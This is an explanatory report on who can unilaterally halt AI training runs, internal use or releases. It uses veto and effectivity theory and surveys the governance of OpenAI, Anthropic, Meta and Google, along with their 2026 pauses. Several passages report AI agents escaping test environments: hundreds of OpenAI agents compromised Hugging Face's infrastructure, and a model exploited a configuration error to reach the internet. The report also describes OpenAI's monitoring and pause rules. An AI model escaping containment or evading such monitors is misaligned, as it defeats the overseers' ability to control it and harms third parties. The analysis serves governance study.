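# Who can unilaterally halt a risky AI training run or deployment

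## What does it mean to be able to halt an AI system alone?

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI systems of its time. Only a few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build such models, and each model takes months of computation on thousands of specialised chips before anyone outside the company can use it. Many of these companies' employees want a way to slow this work down. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) recounts that in July 2026 more than 1,200 of them signed a public call for an international capacity to pace the development of automated AI.

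Whether someone can halt an AI system alone depends on what is being stopped and what counts as having the power to stop it. A halt can mean stopping a training run, a company's internal use of a model, a public release or a service that is already running, and it can last an afternoon or be permanent. The power to halt is partly technical and partly a matter of who controls what. An engineer with the right credentials can end a computation in seconds, but a minister who wants the same result may need a statute, a court and the company's compliance.

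### From training run to running service

A model consists mainly of its weights, a huge collection of numbers that start out more or less random. During a training run, chips pass text, images or other data through the model, measure how far its output is from what the developer wants, and adjust the weights a little to reduce the difference. They repeat this a vast number of times. Engineers periodically save a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint, so that they can resume after a crash without starting over. The developer then runs shorter rounds of further training to shape how the model answers questions, reasons through problems and uses software tools.

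Once a model's weights exist, anyone with a copy and enough chips can run it. Before any release, the developer's own staff test the model and may also use it to write code, run experiments or help build its successor. If the developer then sells access, it usually keeps the weights on machines it owns or rents, and customers send requests over the internet, either directly or through a distributor such as a cloud company. A developer can also publish the weights for anyone to download (open weights), but it cannot recall them afterwards.

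Law can reach this process at many points. Curl and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Mapping AI Policy*, a primer for lawmakers, go through seven: chip makers, cloud providers, data suppliers, developers, the businesses that deploy applications, the platforms that support them, and end users. They also warn that interventions further upstream are blunter. For a halt this means that withholding chips from a company stops its harmless work along with its dangerous work. Their map follows the supply chain, while a halt can also begin with a company's own staff or with the state. Sorted by stage, the cooperation that a model needs looks roughly like this:

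| Stage | Who has to cooperate | What a halt at this stage leaves in place |
|---|---|---|
| Training run | Engineers, the managers who allot the chips, the owner of the compute, the state | Checkpoints, earlier models, the know-how |
| Internal use | Staff, management, the owner of the compute, the state | The weights, and whatever code or results the model has already produced |
| Release | Management, the distributor if there is one, the state | Internal use |
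| Running service | Operations staff, management, the owner of the compute, the distributor, the state | The weights, and internal use too unless the halt covers it |
| Open weights, once public | Only the user and the owner of the user's chips | Every copy that someone has already downloaded |

Much of this cooperation involves no explicit agreement to the training run. A state rarely gives formal approval before a run begins; it cooperates by not intervening. An electricity supplier may not know what its power is used for. Such parties could still withdraw their cooperation, but whether that would stop anything depends on how easily the developer can replace them.

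"Stop the AI" can mean ending a training run, refusing to start the next one, barring the developer's own staff from a finished model, holding back a release, switching off a service, cutting off one customer, or deleting the weights. Achieving one of these does not necessarily achieve the others. A developer that cancels a release may still use the model internally every day, and one that ends a training run can resume it from the last checkpoint a month later. Only deletion is hard to undo, and even then the developer knows how to train the model again.

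Perez, a law professor, makes a related point about agents, AI systems that use software tools to carry out tasks without a person approving each step. Many actors share control over them, and stopping their activity at one point may leave it running elsewhere. His example comes from July 2026, when about 700 OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. Hugging Face could stop the intrusion into its own machines but could not halt the agents themselves, because it did not know whose they were.

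### Halting alone and halting together

In ordinary speech, someone "can stop" a project if they hold a senior enough post or if others usually listen to them, so the phrase doesn't distinguish a chief executive from an influential adviser. Social choice theory, the study of how groups make decisions, has a stricter notion. Hervé Moulin and Bezalel Peleg built their 1982 paper, *Cores of effectivity functions and implementation theory*, on what they call an effectivity function. For every group of people and every set of outcomes, it specifies whether the group can force the final outcome to fall within that set. They describe it as a picture of the blocking power of coalitions, which is close to what a halt requires.

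Peleg (1998), in *Effectivity functions, game forms, games, and rights*, spells out the "can". A group is effective for a set of outcomes if it has one joint strategy that lands the result in that set whatever strategies everybody else chooses. To apply this to AI, let H be the set of outcomes in which the activity has stopped. Let C be a group of actors, let a be a joint action of that group, and let b stand for any combination of actions by everyone else. Then C can force a halt if

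*there is an action a such that, for every b, the outcome of (a, b) lies in H.*

An actor has **unilateral power to halt** if the condition holds when C contains only that actor. A group has the power to halt together if the condition holds for the group and for no smaller part of it. Each member of such a group has only a **conditional power to halt**, since the others have to join in. The requirement about smaller parts rules out groups with unnecessary members, such as a night porter and a chief executive who could shut down the data centre alone.

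*Logic for Social Software* (Pauly, 2001) illustrates joint power with a game in which three players each pick a move, and the three moves together select one of three outcomes. Players 1 and 2 can together guarantee a particular outcome whatever player 3 does, but neither can guarantee it alone. If that outcome is "the run stops", players 1 and 2 can jointly halt the run without player 3's consent.

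Two consequences follow from this definition. First, anyone who can force the outcome into one set can force it into any larger set that contains it. An actor who can halt every company's systems can therefore halt any one company's, because every outcome in which all companies have stopped is also one in which that company has stopped. The reverse does not hold. Second, if one actor can halt an activity alone, nobody else can guarantee that it continues, because both guarantees could not be true at once.

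Groups can also combine their separate powers. Peleg calls an effectivity function superadditive when two groups with no members in common, each able to force one outcome, can together force both. If laboratory A can stop its own run and laboratory B can stop its own, A and B together can stop both. If five laboratories each have sole control of their own work, all five must act together to halt all of it. A rival government or a chip supplier might also be able to halt all five, but only if it has an action that works on each of them.

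Whether someone at a real company has unilateral power under this definition depends on which actions the others can take. Peleg restricts his players to legal strategies and explicitly excludes illegal changes, such as a coup. In one of his examples, office staff must not smoke in the presence of a non-smoker, so a single non-smoker can keep the air clear as long as the smokers obey. If they might not obey, the non-smoker has only a right to clear air. Formal authority over an AI system likewise differs from power over it. A board of directors that may order a run to stop has unilateral power in a model where engineers always carry out orders, but if the engineers can ignore the board, its power depends on their cooperation.

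"Whatever everyone else does" can also be read so literally that almost nobody would qualify. A developer that shuts down its own cluster has not ruled out that an employee copied the weights to another country, or that a government could seize the data centre and restart the machines. A claim of unilateral power is best read as covering a stated activity, a stated range of actions by others, and a stated period of time. A developer can typically halt its own run today against the wishes of its customers. The claim that it could keep the run halted for a year against the wishes of its own government needs separate evidence.

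### What a veto can stop

People often describe the power to halt as a veto. The theory of vetoes helps explain this power, but what happens when nobody agrees is a complication.

The sociologist James Coleman separated the power to make a group act from the power to keep it from acting. Coleman (1968), in *Control of Collectivities and the Power of a Collectivity to Act*, a paper that reached most readers through a book of 1971, counted all the ways in which the members of a body could vote and looked at where one member's vote made the difference. Leech (2002), in *The Use of Coleman's Power Indices*, sets out the formulas. With n members, each voting for or against, there are 2ⁿ possible patterns of votes. Let W be the number of patterns that lead to action, and let s be the number of those in which a given member is decisive, so that action would fail if that member switched sides. Then:

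- the group's power to act is W / 2ⁿ;
- the member's power to prevent action is s / W;
- the member's power to initiate action is s / (2ⁿ − W).

In one hypothetical case, a model goes on sale only if the developer, the compute supplier and the distributor all agree. In another, five laboratories can each build a dangerous system without anyone's permission, and "action" means that at least one of them builds one.

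| | Three parties, all must agree | Five laboratories, any one suffices |
|---|---|---|
| Group's power to act | 1/8 | 31/32 |
| One member's power to prevent | 1 | 1/31 |
| One member's power to initiate | 1/7 | 1 |

The distributor in the three-party case can certainly stop the sale but cannot bring it about. A laboratory in the five-way case can ensure that a dangerous system gets built but has almost no power to prevent one from being built. Leech shows that the ratio of a member's power to prevent to its power to initiate equals the chance that the group does not act divided by the chance that it does. The more likely the group is to act, the smaller a member's power to prevent is relative to its power to initiate. *On the Coleman Indices of Voting Power* (Barua, Chakravarty and Roy, 2007) treats the relationship between the two indices rigorously. These fractions assume that every pattern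 of votes is equally likely. Leech uses this assumption to analyse the rights that a rule gives each member, not to claim that people vote at random, so 1/31 is not a forecast about a real laboratory.

Coleman saw the five-laboratory problem in public nuisances such as water pollution and false alarms, which he thought were hard to restrain because of the weaker power of the collectivity to act. In Leech's retelling, any farmer beside a stream can decide to pollute it, but a joint effort to prevent the pollution or clean it up would probably need a majority. A farmer who wants clean water cannot veto the neighbours' pollution, and the group that could restrain them must first agree to do so.

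The political scientist George Tsebelis gave the veto its standard modern definition. In *Decision Making in Political Systems* (1995), a veto player is an individual or collective actor who must agree before the status quo can change. His later book *Veto Players* (2002) distinguishes institutional veto players, whom a constitution names (the US president, House and Senate), from partisan ones, such as the parties in a governing coalition. Large changes become harder as veto players become more numerous, further apart in their views and more united internally. The 1995 article quotes a leader of the Danish liberal party on governing in a coalition: "We could stop everything we did not like." The leader called this a problem, because such a government has to stay out of any area where its parties cannot compromise.

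A veto preserves whatever happens by default, so a veto player can use it to halt an AI system only if running the system would be a change from that default. Suppose a model sits unreleased on a company's servers and its release needs the safety director's signature. The default is no release, so the director can halt it alone by doing nothing. If the model has instead been on sale for months and withdrawing it needs the same signature, the director's veto can only keep it on sale, and anyone who wants it withdrawn must persuade the director. Tsebelis concedes in a footnote that "default outcome" would be more accurate than "status quo", his usual term, and the distinction matters for AI systems. Committee members have very different powers if a training run continues unless they vote to end it than if it lapses every month unless they vote to renew it. The size of the majority required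 for such votes is another design choice with its own drawbacks.

When many actors can veto a government's decisions, it takes longer to ban a dangerous system and longer to repeal the ban once it is law.

### Halting in reply to a move

Some actors fit neither definition. They need nobody's consent and can stop the activity if they know what the developer is doing, but they have no single action that works whatever the developer does.

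Imagine a regulator with the authority to close either of two data centres, A or B, but not both at once. A developer can run its training at either site.

| | Developer trains at A | Developer trains at B |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator closes A | The run stops | The run continues |
| Regulator closes B | The run continues | The run stops |

Each column contains a stop, so whichever site the developer chooses, the regulator has an order that ends the run. Neither row contains only stops, so no single order ends the run at both sites. If the regulator must choose an order without knowing the site, and the developer picks the site by tossing a coin, the regulator stops the run half the time.

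Pauly calls an actor alpha-effective if it has one action that works whatever the others do, and beta-effective if it has a suitable reply to each thing they might do. Beta-effectiveness is the weaker ability. In the notation used earlier, alpha-effectiveness is "there is an a such that for every b", and beta-effectiveness is "for every b there is an a". Player 2 in his three-player game is in the regulator's position. For each combination of moves by the other two players, she has a move that produces the outcome, but she has to know which combination she is facing.

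Peleg gives an example with the same structure, in which two people must each wear a white or blue shirt. If they dress at the same moment, neither can make sure that the colours match, but if the second person dresses after seeing the first, she can match every time. Only the order of play and what she can see have changed. Logicians are still working out how to reason about this. Newman, Gerding and colleagues (2026) extend a formal logic of strategic ability so that it can specify the order in which agents choose, and they characterise which outcomes a group can then enforce.

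Inspection can be as useful to a regulator as broader power to shut down sites. The regulator could halt training unilaterally if it acquired authority over both sites. It could instead require developers to declare where they train and bar them from moving afterwards, so that a developer must openly commit to a site before the regulator acts. This works only if the developer declares truthfully or the regulator can detect its lies.

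The two-site example also overstates the regulator's power, because it lets the developer choose only once. Suppose the developer can resume the run at the other site from its last checkpoint, and each new closing order lifts the previous one. As a toy calculation, say the regulator needs 72 hours to find and close the active site, and the developer needs 24 hours to restart elsewhere. The run then computes for 72 of every 96 hours, or three quarters of the time. If the regulator cuts its delay to 6 hours, the run computes for 6 of every 30 hours, or one fifth of the time, so it is much slower but still not halted.

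### One system, or every system like it

Stopping one company's model is a different task from stopping every comparable model, and simple arithmetic shows how much they differ. The example uses invented numbers and assumes, for now, that each party decides independently.

Suppose a training run needs three suppliers, none of whom the developer can replace, and each independently refuses with probability 0.1. All three agree with probability 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729, so at least one refusal blocks the run about 27% of the time, even though each supplier is likely to sell. Now suppose five laboratories could each build the same kind of dangerous system, and each independently refrains with probability 0.9. Although each laboratory is likely to hold back, all five do so with probability 0.9⁵, or about 59%, which leaves a 41% chance that at least one builds it.

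The whole class of systems appears easier to stop than a single run, at 59% against 27%, only because each laboratory is assumed to be nine times as likely to refuse as each supplier. If each laboratory had the supplier's probability of 0.1, all five would refrain once in 100,000 cases. One refusal is enough to stop a single run, but stopping a class of systems requires every potential builder to refuse. For all five laboratories to hold back 90% of the time, each would have to refrain with a probability of about 0.98, and every additional laboratory raises that requirement.

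A supplier's refusal counts as a halt only for as long as nobody else will sell the developer the same input, so adding replacement suppliers changes the first calculation. If the developer has two possible sources for each of the three inputs, and each source still refuses with probability 0.1, both sources of a given input refuse only 1% of the time. The chance that the run lacks something it needs falls from 27% to about 3%.

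The assumption of independence matters fairly little in absolute terms for the three suppliers. The run stalls 10% of the time if they always refuse together, perhaps because they all follow the same official advice, and 30% of the time if their refusals never coincide. The range is much wider for the five laboratories, which all refrain 90% of the time if their lapses always coincide and 50% of the time if no two ever lapse together. Independence is the least believable part of the example because real laboratories watch one another, and it could fail in either direction. Shared evidence of danger or a common rule would make them hold back together. Fear of losing ground to a competitor would make each less likely to refrain, in which case the 0.9 itself is wrong.

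### What to ask of a claimed power

When somebody says that a person, company or government "can shut it down", four questions turn the claim into something that one can check.

A claim that someone can halt an AI system alone should specify whether that power covers a training run, a model's internal use, a release, a service or a set of weights, and whether it applies to one developer or all of them. For example, a distributor may be able to stop sales through its own channel by dropping a model from its catalogue, but the developer may still sell the model directly.

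Whether someone can halt an AI system alone depends on whose cooperation the halt requires. It may need the engineers to obey, the cloud provider to look up an account or the courts to refuse an injunction, and a useful answer names each party it depends on. Perez examined 1,213 incidents of harm from AI systems, after filtering, and found no stop in roughly 80% of them. Where a stop had been possible and nobody made one, the missing element was mostly legal or institutional for informational, economic and societal harms, and mostly technical for physical harms and for agents. Two language models classified the incidents, which concern systems already in use rather than training runs, so the 80% figure does not carry over to a frontier laboratory. The distinction between the right to stop a system and the means of doing it still applies there, because someone may have only one of the two.

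Ways to halt an AI system differ in speed. An engineer's command works in seconds, whereas refusing to deliver next year's chips does not affect this year's run. Anyone who can only halt a system in response to a problem also needs time to discover the problem. If the halt takes effect after the weights have left the company, the model may keep running elsewhere even though the company has stopped.

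A description of someone's power to halt an AI system should include how long the halt would last. The US order of June 2026 that led Anthropic to withdraw its model Claude Fable 5 from all users kept it offline for less than three weeks. Checkpoints make a stopped training run easy to resume, so the description should also include who can restart the run and what they would need to do that.

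## Who inside an AI developer can stop a training run or a release?

In an ordinary company, shareholders elect the directors, the directors appoint a chief executive, and the chief executive gives orders to managers and engineers. Some AI developers have added another body, such as a non-profit parent, a trust or a safety committee, to protect a stated mission from financial pressure. Any of these people might want to stop a model while the others want to carry on, and their means of doing so differ:

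| Actor | What it can do itself | What it needs from others | Who could undo the halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executive | Order a run, internal use, a release or a service to stop | Staff who obey | The board |
| Board of directors | Overrule or dismiss the chief executive | A majority of directors, and staff who accept the result | Whoever elects the directors; staff who threaten to leave |
| Safety committee | Use whatever powers the board or charter has given it | Information from management, and compliance | The full board, unless an outside agreement protects the committee |
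| Controlling shareholder | Replace directors | Directors who then act | Nobody inside the company, while control lasts |
| Non-profit parent or trust | Replace some or all directors | Directors who then act | Whoever can amend or dissolve its rights |
| Staff | Refuse to work, or leave | Enough colleagues who do the same | Managers who find replacements |

The chief executive has the broadest power to halt work, since one order can cover everything from training to a running service. An engineer might be able to stop a training run faster, but managers who disagree can restart it. Directors, shareholders and trustees mostly have to instruct or replace the chief executive, which takes longer, and a chief executive with enough support can resist.

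### OpenAI's board in November 2023

In 2023 a non-profit board governed OpenAI, including the for-profit company in which Microsoft had invested billions of dollars. According to Time's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes*, the directors had no duty to increase profits for shareholders, so they were free to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, at the risk of wrecking a company worth more than $80 billion. They dismissed him on 17 November, saying they had lost confidence in him. Microsoft offered to hire Altman and any colleagues who followed him, more than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave, and venture capitalists pressed for his return. Altman was reinstated five days after his dismissal, and two of the directors who had removed him resigned.

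No court or regulator overturned the board's decision. The directors kept their formal authority and could have refused to give in, but they would then have governed a company with hardly any employees. They could have ended the work at OpenAI, but most of the same people would probably have resumed it at Microsoft, which already had access to OpenAI's technology.

The crisis is only indirect evidence about stopping a model, because the board removed a person and never ordered a halt to a training run or a release. Staff who revolted over a popular chief executive might have accepted a two-month delay for extra tests, particularly if the directors had explained the danger. The directors gave the public very little explanation for the dismissal. A board that withholds approval from an unreleased model also has an advantage, because the model stays unreleased unless the board approves it.

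A halt could also be harder to sustain than Altman's dismissal. The employees' threat to leave would work just as well against an order to stop a model, provided that another company offered them the same work. Dismissing Altman took one vote, but a halt has to last as long as the danger does, while the staff's equity loses value. The five days do show that the board's power over OpenAI depended on the staff and the main investor.

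### OpenAI's safety committee

OpenAI's October 2025 reorganisation gives one body an explicit right to hold back a model. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* sets out the terms. The for-profit business became a public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept the sole power to appoint and remove all the company's directors. OpenAI also made commitments to the attorneys general of Delaware, where it is registered, and California, where it is based.

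Under the Delaware commitments, the Safety and Security Committee stays with the non-profit. It can require safeguards up to and including "halting the release of models or AI systems", even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. The company's directors must not consider stockholders' financial interests when deciding safety and security issues, so management cannot properly object to the committee's requirements because of lost revenue.

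The clause mentions release but not training or internal use. The committee might argue that pausing a training run is one of the safeguards it may require, but management could dispute that reading. The non-profit's board has broader power because it can replace the company's directors, who can order any of the company's work to stop, but this requires several people to act in turn.

Both routes depend on much the same people. Transformer found that the two boards were virtually identical and judged that the members largely deferred to Altman. The only member who was not on both boards was Zico Kolter, a computer scientist who chairs the committee. Under the agreement with California's attorney general, he must sit on the non-profit's board and not on the company's. If the committee blocked a release and management appealed to the non-profit's board, nearly everyone hearing the appeal would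 also be a director of the company that wanted to sell the model.

The public does not know whether the committee has ever used its power. In a November 2025 interview with the Associated Press, Kolter declined to say whether it had halted a release or demanded changes to one, because its proceedings are confidential. The committee could also influence a release without a formal order, since a developer that expects a refusal may delay on its own. The lack of a publicly known order is therefore weak evidence about how much influence the committee has.

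The attorneys general make the committee harder to override than the 2023 board was. If OpenAI abolished or ignored the committee, the two attorneys general would have grounds to object, and employees could not make them back down by threatening to resign. But the attorneys general could also agree to change the terms. A legal scholar told Fortune (2026) that if OpenAI's structure made it hard to go public at a reasonable valuation, he would not be surprised if the company asked for a modification. Altman said in September 2026 that OpenAI had delayed its plans to go public.

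OpenAI and Microsoft also had a joint Deployment Safety Board, with members from both companies, which reviewed releases but had no role in training. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told the New York Times in 2024 that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 in Bing in India without the board's approval. Microsoft at first disputed this. The board's current status is unclear. The 2025 terms listed by Transformer give Microsoft a 27% stake in OpenAI and access to its models until 2032, but neither gives Microsoft the right to hold back a model.

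### Anthropic's trust and its founders

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, but its outside check is a trust. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes five trustees with backgrounds in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise, whom the company tries to insulate from any financial interest in its success. The trust holds a special class of stock, Class T, which lets it elect and remove some of the directors. That number was to rise over time to a majority of the board.

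That majority lasted 38 days. The business ethicist Ewan Kingston dates its start to 14 April 2026, when Anthropic announced that directors appointed by the trust outnumbered the rest. One of them, Jay Kreps, stepped down on 22 May. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post that works out the arrangements from the company's certificate of incorporation, reports that his seat was still empty in October. At that point the trust had chosen three directors and shareholders had chosen three, and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie.

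If the trust's three directors had wanted to delay a model in those months and the other three, including Amodei, had wanted to release it, Amodei's casting vote would have decided the matter in favour of release. If tied motions had failed instead, the trust's three directors could have blocked any release that needed the board's approval. No such split is publicly known.

#### What the stock listing changed

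Anthropic listed its shares on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files before selling shares to the American public, describes a new Class F share owned by a company that the seven co-founders formed. This single share carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of every director whom the trust does not choose.

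The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* reported from the filing that the founders decide by majority how to vote the share, so four of them acting together control it and no individual founder does. If the founders cannot reach a majority, the share's votes generally follow those of the ordinary Class A shares, according to Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026). Public investors cannot outvote a united group of founders, however many shares they buy.

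Sources differ on how many of Anthropic's seven board seats the trust controls. NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) says the trust can appoint four of the directors. Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, a weaker source because it is a partly machine-written version of a CTV News story, says the trust elects three directors outright and nominates the seventh. It adds that nobody can appoint or remove the seventh director without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders are likely to control. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026) lends that last point some support by reporting that Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and a co-founder, will sit on the committee.

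The difference matters if the board divides three against three. With four secure seats, the trust could form a majority for a halt over the founders' objection, but with three seats and a nomination, it would need the vote of a director whom the founders had accepted. That director might side with the trust, and the founders' allies could not remove him or her without the trust's agreement, but the trust could not guarantee the vote.

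The listing also changed who can dissolve the trust. Under the original design, a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change the arrangement without the trustees' consent, as a safeguard for investors (*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023). NPR reports that dissolving the trust now requires the approval of all seven co-founders and a majority of shareholders' votes. Any co-founder can therefore block dissolution, and outside investors cannot dissolve the trust alone.

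Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR that in a dispute over whether to delay a model for more testing, founders and employees could ally against the trust and neutralise its rights. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing the same way. The trust is most exposed when all seven founders agree that the trustees are wrong, because it is safe as long as one founder supports it.

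#### From the trustees to a halt

Even with a secure majority of seats, the trustees could not halt a training run or release themselves. Popular AI notes that the filing denies them authority over daily management and strategy, and NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* notes that they cannot dismiss Amodei directly. They would have to persuade or replace the directors they had chosen. The board would then have to instruct or dismiss Amodei, and the staff would have to comply. This route can stop training and internal use as well as release, because a board's authority covers the whole business, but it is slow for a danger that develops within days.

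Trustees also need to know when something is wrong. They advise Anthropic's leaders on major decisions, and before the listing the company had to notify the trust in advance of certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. loops infers that the notice exists so that the trust can act through its directors first. A training run that goes badly involves no transfer, so the trustees would have to learn about it another way.

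By October 2026 the trust had four members: a global health executive, the head of a national security think tank, a former chair of the Federal Reserve and an astrophysicist (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). The fifth seat had been vacant since August, when its holder left to become an Anthropic executive. The trustees choose their own successors. Mowshowitz considers the trust a good governance body rather than an AI safety body, and Kingston also worries that it has little expertise in the risk of losing control of AI systems. Trustees with little such expertise could still commission technical advice, but they would depend more on what the company's own researchers told them.

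Anthropic's trust is not publicly known to have stopped a model against the founders' wishes. The closest known case is a delay they both wanted. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told NPR that this agreement had helped Anthropic hold back Claude Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities, for several months while they felt they were ahead of their competitors.

The financial incentive against a halt is now stronger. NPR puts each Anthropic co-founder's stake at more than $20 billion and the combined holdings of the company's 5,300 employees at an estimated $232 billion, which averages about $44 million per employee, though the distribution is surely uneven. Staff equity helped undo the OpenAI board's decision in 2023. At Anthropic, too, the people who have to carry out a costly halt would lose money from it, and they could see the loss in the share price the same day.

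Public benefit status gives Anthropic's directors some protection if they put its mission ahead of profit. The company warned investors that its mission could lead it to delay or abandon opportunities at shareholders' expense. On the day of the listing, Amodei promised to pace training and deployment for as long as safety required, and not to give in to business or political pressure. He is well placed to keep that promise, but it gives nobody else the power to enforce it.

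Anthropic has also planned for the founders' departure. The Standard reports that once most of them have left and the Class F share is gone, the board will split into three groups serving staggered three-year terms. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic from then on. The founders' agreement matters most now, but the trust's power to force a halt may therefore grow.

### Founder and parent control at Meta and Google

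Meta's arrangement is simpler because Mark Zuckerberg is chief executive and his shares carry extra votes that give him a majority at shareholder meetings. He can halt training, internal use or a release, and he can replace directors who try to reverse his decision. Nobody else inside Meta can force a halt on him. *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (ETV Bharat, 2026) reports that in September 2026 he cited Meta's delay of its Muse model over safety and security concerns. The delay shows him using this power, though no one is known to have resisted.

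Google DeepMind is a division of Google, which Alphabet owns. DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, can stop its work, but his superiors at Google can overrule him. They can also stop DeepMind's training and releases without his agreement. Alphabet's co-founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together hold slightly more than half of the shareholder votes, but neither has a majority alone. In the terms used earlier, they have joint power over Alphabet's board, and each has only conditional power. Neither is publicly known to have used those votes to stop an AI model.

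When one person controls a developer, that person can halt a training run or release quickly, but it is nearly impossible for anyone else inside the company to force a halt. SpaceX owns the AI developer xAI, and according to The Straits Times, its recent stock listing concentrated power in Elon Musk, while Anthropic's listing spreads power among seven founders. With seven people deciding, it is more likely that someone will object, but because they decide by majority, an objector still has to persuade three others.

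### The board committee and auditor in the White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, Donald Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord on advanced AI. The Associated Press (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*, described a voluntary arrangement that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Because the accord is voluntary, any power a committee has to stop a model still comes from the company's charter and its board's decisions.

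OpenAI had a committee with a say over releases before the accord. Anthropic's October filing lists Vas Narasimhan and Chris Liddell as the members of its safety and risk committee, and loops counts both as trust appointees. A committee whose members the founders did not choose could matter in a dispute if the board gives it the right to hold back a model. The accord changes less at Meta, since Zuckerberg can replace any committee member who opposes him.

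The auditor may be the more useful addition. Directors and trustees get most of their information about a training run from the managers who want to finish it. An auditor with access to internal tests could warn the committee before a release, or while staff are using a dangerous model within the company. How much this helps depends on who selects and pays the auditor, whether the audit covers training and internal use, and whether the findings go directly to the board or through management first. An auditor who finds a serious danger can refuse to approve the company's controls, or resign, but cannot end the run.

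## What have developers halted on their own, and what did it achieve?

In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta each stopped or held back some of their own AI work. No authority is known to have ordered the stops listed below, and no company is known to have asked permission. As far as is publicly known, Google and Meta only held back releases, while OpenAI and Anthropic also interrupted training.

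Several of the interruptions affected reinforcement learning (RL), a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and a scoring system rewards successful attempts. The model may run code and use other software during RL, so it can do harm before its release.

| Developer and period | What stopped | What carried on | How long | Condition for restarting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February | General release of Claude Mythos | Releases of other models | About four months | Not given |
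| OpenAI, July | Research use of frontier models that could execute code or use internet tools | Other research use | Varied by workload | OpenAI's judgement that each workload was safe |
| OpenAI, August | RL on its latest models meant for release | Smaller training runs and evaluations | Two weeks | Stronger isolation and monitoring |
| OpenAI, August | Its largest planned RL run | Smaller training runs and evaluations | Until 28 August | More evidence that the model behaved as intended |
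| Anthropic, summer | RL in higher-risk environments, and outside cyber tests | Other training | Several weeks | Security criteria for each reassigned team |
| OpenAI, September | Training, evaluation and tool use of its most capable models | Probably customers' access | 11 days | OpenAI's confidence in new safeguards |
| OpenAI, September | The October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Probably internal use, from 1 October | Open-ended | Not given |
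| Meta, by September | Release of a Muse model | Not given | Not given | Not given |
| Google, September | General release of Gemini 4 Argon | Access for a restricted group | Open-ended | Not given |
| Anthropic, November | Early training of its next model | Smaller-scale research | At least six weeks | Anthropic's satisfaction with its own progress |
| Anthropic, November | General release of some frontier models | Other releases | Open-ended | Better detection and prevention of misuse |
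| Anthropic, November | Use of each new frontier model to improve later ones | Safety, security and alignment work | 14 days per model | None beyond the wait |

### OpenAI's summer pauses

OpenAI's first halt came after the intrusion at Hugging Face, which the company traced to its own agents on 20 July. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a more restricted way of executing code, then reviewed the workloads one at a time to decide which could safely resume.

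OpenAI's August pause was also a response to early evidence that Astra, a model it had not yet released, might reach the Critical level for hacking ability in the company's safety framework. On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused RL for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It was also holding back its largest planned RL run while it used smaller runs and evaluations to check the model's behaviour and its own safeguards. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026), that run restarted on 28 August.

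OpenAI used the time to separate risky workloads from the internet and from each other, and to monitor more of them. Its monitoring had focused on frontier RL runs and models staff used internally. It now covers all RL training and evaluation with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, and all tool use by Astra. Automated detectors check for signs of problems such as unauthorised access or data theft, and OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of a concern arising. For the most serious alerts, the safety, security and research teams then have another 30 minutes to confirm a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity.

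This rule makes stopping the default, so a worried employee doesn't have to persuade colleagues that the activity is dangerous. But even if everyone meets these targets, the activity could continue for about an hour after the system first flags the concern.

OpenAI reported "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no figure for either. It estimated that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computation being monitored, an overhead that continues after the pause. On 18 August, a significant number of Astra workloads still had to be moved to more secure environments, with safety and alignment work given priority. *OpenAI Begins Rollout of New Powerful AI Model GPT-6 Astra* (AFP, September 2026) reported that Astra's limited release began on 3 September, so the pause may have delayed the model but did not cancel it.

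### The September pause

The new controls did not prevent another escape in September, when a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped the affected run and announced that it would "pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models. Inference means running an existing model, so the halt covered internal use as well as training. When the pause ended, OpenAI announced the return of only RL training and internal inference, which suggests that customers had kept their access.

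NDTV's syndicated report *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* dates the escape to 2 September, which is almost certainly wrong. OpenAI's post of 23 October, as The Tribune quotes it, dates the restart to 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, so the pause started on 20 September. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026) dates the escape itself to 20 September. The simplest explanation is a typo that dropped the zero from "September 20".

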